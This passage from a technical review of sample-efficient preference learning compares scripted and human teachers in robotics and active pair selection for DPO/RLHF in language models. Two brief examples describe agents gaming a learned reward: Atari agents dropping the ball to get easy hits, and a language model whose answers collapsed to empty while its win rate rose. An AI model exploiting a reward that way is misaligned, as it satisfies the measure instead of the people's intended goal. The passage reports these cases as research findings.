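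The ranking of methods also changed when the teacher made mistakes. On Cheetah, SURF was often the worst of four methods, probably because its pseudo-labels multiplied the teacher's errors. RUNE tended to be the most stable. RIME, the only one designed to handle mistaken answers, came first in 6 per cent of the Cheetah comparisons.

### How people differ from scripts

Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted answers on the same tasks. On simulated robots, 700 human answers were worth between 350 and 700 scripted ones. On most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers were often worth about 3,300 scripted ones. Each human result comes from a single run, so these ratios are rough.

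The researchers had also made the robotics tasks easier for people to judge by removing the original rewards' penalty for strong turning forces at the joints, which nobody can see in a video. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, feedback from people worked significantly better than feedback from the script. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which proved a useful hint.

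Human teachers can also trap an agent when they try to encourage exploration, as happened to agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games. In Pong and Breakout, the teachers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. A script that flips answers at random would never produce this failure, because its errors do not consistently favour a different goal.

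Ibarz and colleagues separated these causes using two tests that other teams can copy. They plotted the learned reward against the game's score, which showed whether the reward model had learned the right goal. They then gave a scripted teacher various error rates, including the 5 to 10 per cent they had seen in people. Errors at the human rates did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. If a human-taught agent fails in a game where random errors do little harm, the people were probably teaching something other than the score.

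People also judge things that a sum of rewards leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared clips, each shown with its true return above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. However, the volunteers could use the displayed return when they were unsure, so their answers do not show how well people would do without it.

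A person may also consider what the agent could do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a choice between a risky route and a safe one. Someone may prefer the risky route if they think the agent is skilled, and the safe one otherwise. If they misjudge the agent's ability, their answers can teach it the wrong policy. B-Pref's teachers cannot make this mistake, because they add up only the rewards inside the clip.

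Researchers still commonly use scripted teachers for their main tests. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained video model to spread as few as ten answers to thousands of other pairs of recorded clips. On the simulated tasks, the answers came from a script with access to the true reward. A person who made random errors 10 per cent of the time would get at least one of ten answers wrong in about 65 per cent of runs, and the method could copy that error to many similar pairs.

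Much of the human evidence comes from experts. Adikari and colleagues tested their own system by each giving it 200 answers, which took under 30 minutes. One favoured speed and the other favoured calm movement. The resulting robots moved in visibly different ways, but the researchers describe the test only as a proof of concept.

Three recent studies offer useful designs for testing with people:

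- For *CRED* (2026), 25 people from a university campus answered six queries per task. Instructions told them about trade-offs such as the extra energy a robot uses on grass, so the researchers could check the learned rewards against known ones. They also asked how mentally demanding the queries were, and participants found the new method's queries easier.
- For *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. Fixing the time instead of the number of answers gives no advantage to an interface whose questions take longer.
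- For *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), researchers turned live feedback from 50 people into comparisons. They reported results for all 50 as well as for the 15 with the best scores on cognitive tests. Reporting only the best teachers would have hidden how the method copes with ordinary ones.

Practice can also change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), some participants received two sets of six practice pairs, with corrections, before 50 real ones. The practice was meant to teach them to answer the way a reward model assumes. A paper should therefore describe any training its teachers received, because a team that skips that training may get different answers.

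### A checklist for reading a claim

- Whose answers did the researchers use? If a script answered, check whether it made mistakes and on which pairs. If people answered, check whether they were the researchers themselves, how many took part, and whether they saw the true reward.
- Which costs does the count of answers leave out? Look for demonstrations, labelled data from earlier tasks, extra environment steps, discarded pairs and longer clips. Convert the total into hours of human time.
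- What is the baseline? It should be a recent method, tuned as carefully as the new one and run with the same budget and number of steps. Random queries are an essential baseline for any claim about choosing queries.
- Which part of the method earned the gain? Look for a test that removes one part at a time. Most of PreferenceEKF's lead, for example, remained when it drew its queries at random.
- At what level of performance does the saving apply? A claim such as "half the answers" should come with a target and results at several budgets.
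- How many runs support the result, and what does the "±" mean? With five runs, a standard deviation is 2.2 times as large as a standard error, so the same results look much more certain when a paper prints standard errors.

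## Choosing comparisons for language models

Chatbot developers train language models on the same kind of comparison, except that the teacher compares two answers to one prompt instead of two clips. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, so even the first comparisons show coherent text. A language model can produce new behaviour by sampling more answers to the same prompt, whereas a robot has to act to reach new situations. The program therefore has to choose which prompts to use and which two of the sampled answers to show the teacher.

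Some methods fit a separate reward model, as in the earlier sections. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO treats a change in an answer's probability as its reward. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\pi$ is the current model, the implied reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

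With $\beta=0.2$, an answer that has become 20 times as likely has an implied reward of 0.6, and one that has become 20 times less likely has an implied reward of −0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first then has a 0.77 chance of being preferred to the second. DPO adjusts the language model until these predictions fit the labels.

### Choosing prompts and pairs

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used the implied reward to decide which pairs to label. In each round, their program:

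1. draws a few thousand prompts at random and generates two answers to each;
2. calculates the gap between the two implied rewards;
3. sends the 128 pairs with the largest gaps to GPT-4, which acts as the teacher;
4. goes back to the original model and trains it on all the labels so far.

A second version first keeps the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable.

The model is most confident about the pairs with the largest gaps. Muldrew and colleagues reasoned that these pairs are worth choosing because a confident mistake changes the model most. But if the size of that change were all that mattered, a large-gap pair would be better than an evenly balanced one only if the model were wrong about it more than half the time. Later results suggest a simpler reason to choose large gaps, which is that two answers of clearly different quality make a good training example.

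The researchers tested the method with nine runs on two models of about 0.8 billion parameters, one writing positive film reviews and the other summarising online posts. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. On reviews, 256 labels on chosen pairs gave a win rate of 82 per cent, against 76 per cent for random pairs. Random pairs would have needed about 450 labels to reach 82 per cent. With 768 labels, the lead was only 2 points. On summaries, 256 labels on chosen pairs did as well as 512 on random pairs, but standard errors of about 1 point make that saving uncertain. Choosing the first batch of 128 pairs brought no gain on either task, because every implied reward is zero until training starts.

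*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) does the opposite. Its method, ADPO, goes through a fixed set of pairs and requests a label only when the implied gap is below 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.82. For the other pairs, it trains on the model's own predictions, much as SURF does with robots. One formula in the paper reverses this rule, but the text and the label counts match the version described here.

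With a 7-billion-parameter model and 32,000 labels from an existing dataset, ADPO averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks. Plain DPO scored 58.7 with all 62,000 labels, so the paper reports that ADPO needed about half as many. However, plain DPO had already scored 58.6 after 35,700 labels. When Ji and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels, ADPO scored about 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, so choosing the pairs did not help by itself. Most of ADPO's lead came from one test of truthfulness, and it scored lower than plain DPO on mathematics and general knowledge. Ji and colleagues did not measure win rates in this experiment.

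The two rules are easy to confuse because the papers present both as ways of using the model's uncertainty. *CoAct* (2026), which combines human and AI labels, describes Muldrew and colleagues' rule as choosing the smallest gaps. Anyone comparing published results should check which rule the researchers used.

Prompts can overlap just as pairs of clips can, so the method in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) also favours prompts unlike those already labelled. It measures how much prompts differ with a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy, as PEBBLE does for a robot's states. Labels chosen for one model may also suit another poorly. *ActiveDPO* (2025) trained two models on the same three sets of comparisons and found that each set helped them to markedly different degrees.

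### Choosing among sampled answers

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, took the prompts as given and chose between 100 sampled answers to each. Their reward model has an extra random input, and each value of that input gives a different plausible reward function. The best of their methods, double Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw one reward function and take the answer it scores highest.
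2. Draw another reward function and take its highest-scoring answer.
3. If the two answers are the same, draw again. After a set number of failures, pick the second answer at random.

The researchers compared this with three alternatives. The baseline shows two random answers. Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward estimate and favours answers that score well. Infomax applies disagreement sampling to the 100 answers.

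The answers came from Gemini Nano, a small language model. A simulated judge built on the much larger Gemini Pro labelled 32 pairs at a time. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer labels than choosing pairs at random, and also beat the other two methods. Some of the same researchers later put the reduction in labels, in this and similar work, at two to five times. The experiment did not train the language model. To answer a new prompt, the program generated 100 answers and returned the one that the reward model scored highest, so identifying the best answers mattered most.

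Sampling does not help if the model almost never produces a good answer. If a good answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a thousand pairs have only about a 2 per cent chance of containing it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, therefore changed how the model trains. Their method, XPO, compares an answer from the current model with one from the original model. It then minimises

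$$\alpha\sum_i \ln\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)+L_{\text{DPO}},$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the original model's answer to prompt $x_i$ and $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is the usual loss on the labels. The first term makes the original model's answers less likely. Since probabilities sum to 1, other answers become more likely, including ones that no teacher has seen. The labels can still pull an answer back if it keeps winning.

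Xie and colleagues proved that DPO without such a term can fail badly, even when the teacher labels new answers throughout training. In a task with only two possible answers, it can stay stuck with the worse one for up to $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 6 rounds for $\beta=0.05$ but 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$. XPO's guarantee holds even if the original model is unlikely to give good answers. In a preliminary experiment, XPO needed significantly less preference data to match versions of DPO that do not explore in this way.

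Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that many exploration bonuses depend on averages over the current model's answers, and that these averages are hard to estimate from few labels. Zhang's method calculates its bonus from past comparisons instead, and did consistently better than strong alternatives.

### One prompt with four answers

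*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduces two newer rules that pair a good answer with a poor one. Double reverse Thompson sampling picks the best answer under one plausible reward function and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the highest plausible reward for one answer and the lowest plausible reward for the other.

Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain from a shirt. The model gives four answers, and three equally plausible reward functions score them:

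| Answer | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: correct, with an unusual tip | 1.0, 1.6, 3.1 | 1.9 |
| C: rambling and perhaps harmful | −3.4, −2.2, −0.4 | −2.0 |
| D: about a different subject | −1.8, −1.8, −1.8 | −1.8 |

If the averages also serve as DPO's implied rewards, and DeltaUCB allows one standard deviation either way, the methods choose these pairs:

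| Method | Pair for the annotator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any of the six | each has a one-in-six chance |
| Muldrew and colleagues | A and C | largest gap, 4.0 |
| Ji and colleagues | A and B, or C and D | gaps below 1.5; the model labels the other four pairs |
| Infomax | C and D | C's chance of winning ranges from 0.17 to 0.80 |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B | each is best under at least one function |
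| Double reverse Thompson sampling | most often A and C | A is best, and C worst, under two of the three |
| DeltaUCB | B and C | B could score 2.8 and C −3.2 |
| XPO | one answer from the current model, one from the original | it does not use the scores |

Infomax selects two poor answers for labeling, while double Thompson sampling selects two good ones. Learning which good answer is better helps a program that will return the best of its samples. DPO trains on the labeled pair itself, and A and C show the model much more clearly what to do and what to avoid.

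### Tests at larger scale

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules on about 60,000 prompts. Thirty open models each answered every prompt, and a large language model was the judge. The researchers then used each rule's labels to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the gains for seven of the rules, in percentage points over the starting model.

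| How the pairs were chosen | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 answers | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large model's answer assumed better than small model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

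Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the language model and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, Infomax and double Thompson sampling were clearly worse than random pairs for DPO. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels trained a better language model than 60,000 labels on random pairs, at least a sixfold reduction. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

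Those figures include labels but not the computation needed to generate 30 answers to every prompt. Much of the gain also came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. Double reverse Thompson sampling gained 25.9 points there, while random pairs gained 7.7. On school mathematics, the gains were only 5.5 and 2.4 points. When the researchers replaced DPO with two related training methods, random pairs did much better, but only with large datasets.

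The largest reported saving in labels comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model, with labels from a simulated judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and used infomax, with 100 small reward networks, to choose two for the judge to compare. They updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the language model matched the win rate of a baseline that used 200,000. People took 56 seconds to judge chatbot responses in *PERSONAJUDGE*. At that rate, needing 180,000 fewer labels would save 2,800 hours.

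Choosing pairs accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. The baseline collected all its labels on the starting model's answers before any training. A version that updated after every batch but chose its pairs at random also did much better than the baseline. This version relied on a small change to the training signal. Normally, if one answer has a 0.7 chance of winning, its training signal is 0.2 and the other answer's is -0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to both signals, which prevented the sudden collapse in performance they saw in earlier methods of this kind.

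The paper also extends fitted curves to project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion labels under the baseline, a thousandfold reduction. That billion would be 5,000 times the number of prompts in the training set.

Infomax helped in this experiment but not in Melikidze and colleagues' test with DPO, probably because the labels served different purposes. Asghari and colleagues' program has the judge label the most uncertain pair to improve the reward model. It also trains the language model on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16, which need no label. With DPO, the language model has to train on the uncertain pair itself.

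Choosing pairs with a large gap does not always beat random selection with DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' method on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 training examples per task, several judges and three runs per setting. Training on random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. With the full GPT-5 as the judge, models trained on random pairs beat the starting model 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for models trained on chosen pairs.

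Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own answers are varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. Large predicted gaps may have worked for Melikidze and colleagues because their answers came from 30 models that differed widely in ability, so a large gap usually meant a real difference in quality. Two answers from one model may be almost equally good even when their implied rewards differ. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so others might have done better.

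Their results also show that win rates can mislead. In one run with a 2-billion-parameter model and a judge trained for safety, the answers grew shorter until all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate rose above 70 per cent. Choosing pairs seemed to prevent this kind of collapse on some tasks, but the protection is unreliable. On another task, the chosen pairs led to a large average drop in general ability, while random pairs did not.

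### Whether human answers still limit training

Most of the labels in these experiments came from models. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a label from a language model costs one or two cents, and at that price there is little reason to choose pairs carefully. In Oh and colleagues' test, selection raised the time for each round of labelling and training from 9 to 181 seconds on one graphics processor. At $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents a round, more than the price of several model labels. A human label costs $1.30 or more, so selection can save money when people do the labelling, provided that it reduces the number of labels needed.

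Some pairs need no label. In the last row of the table above, the program treated a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. This gave the best DPO result but a poor reward model, and it did much worse with the two alternatives to DPO. It also gives no useful information on matters where the larger model is wrong.

Software can directly grade answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a program that must pass a set of tests. Asghari and colleagues show a multiple-choice problem about walking speeds that the baseline model got wrong and their own model got right. A check against the answer key would have been enough to label those answers, but not to determine which of two correct explanations was clearer.

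Checking whether a model's labels can be trusted still requires people. Before choosing a model to provide labels, Muldrew and colleagues asked two models to judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 only about 60 per cent. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, those figures would correspond to accuracies of about 95 and 72 per cent, or 0.70 and 0.15 bits of information per label. But consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer is also perfectly consistent.

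The supply of human judgments therefore no longer limits how many general-purpose comparisons a team can collect. Human judgments are still scarce in specialist fields and less widely used languages, where labels are especially expensive, as Melikidze and colleagues note. People may also be unable to compare model answers unaided as those answers become more complex. Asghari and colleagues suggest that a person could instead check a model's argument for why one answer is better.

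### Learning one person's preferences

A general-purpose judge cannot know whether a particular user wants a short answer or a detailed one, and few users will answer more than a handful of questions. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, deal with this by learning in advance which preferences tend to occur together. Their method, CAPE, asks about one quality at a time, such as a conversational tone, instead of showing pairs of answers. It works in two stages:

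1. Before meeting the user, the program studies complete lists of other people's preferences and learns how they are related.
2. For the new user, it asks the question expected to reveal most, updates its estimate of all the user's preferences, and repeats this up to five times. A language model then writes an answer to suit the predicted preferences.

Suppose half of users are formal and half are casual. Of the formal users, 80 per cent dislike a conversational tone and 90 per cent want definitions. For casual users, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. If a new user dislikes a conversational tone, the chance that they are formal rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the chance that they want definitions rises from 50 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent, although nobody has asked them about definitions.

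Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions, with 50 simulated users for each problem. The program could ask about 15 qualities, but a typical user cared about only two to four. A language model rated how well each answer suited the user, on a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

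| Questions about | No questions, average preferences | Model trained by reinforcement learning, five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social situations | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

The paper emphasizes that CAPE beat the model trained by reinforcement learning by 12 points on average. But a simpler baseline, which uses the average user's preferences and asks no questions, also beat that model on three of the four subjects. CAPE's five questions added 4 to 6 points to this baseline.

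Most of that gain came from the learned relationships between preferences. Without them, the answers stayed close to the no-question baseline however many questions the program asked. Choosing questions adaptively helped much less. Five adaptively chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones.

CAPE needs many preferences from earlier users. In each subject, it learned from 80 problems with 50 users each, or 4,000 lists of preferences. Collecting 15 ratings for each list from real people would take 60,000 answers, or 83 hours at 5 seconds each. Those answers could be reused for many later users, but real people may change their minds or answer less consistently than the simulated users did.
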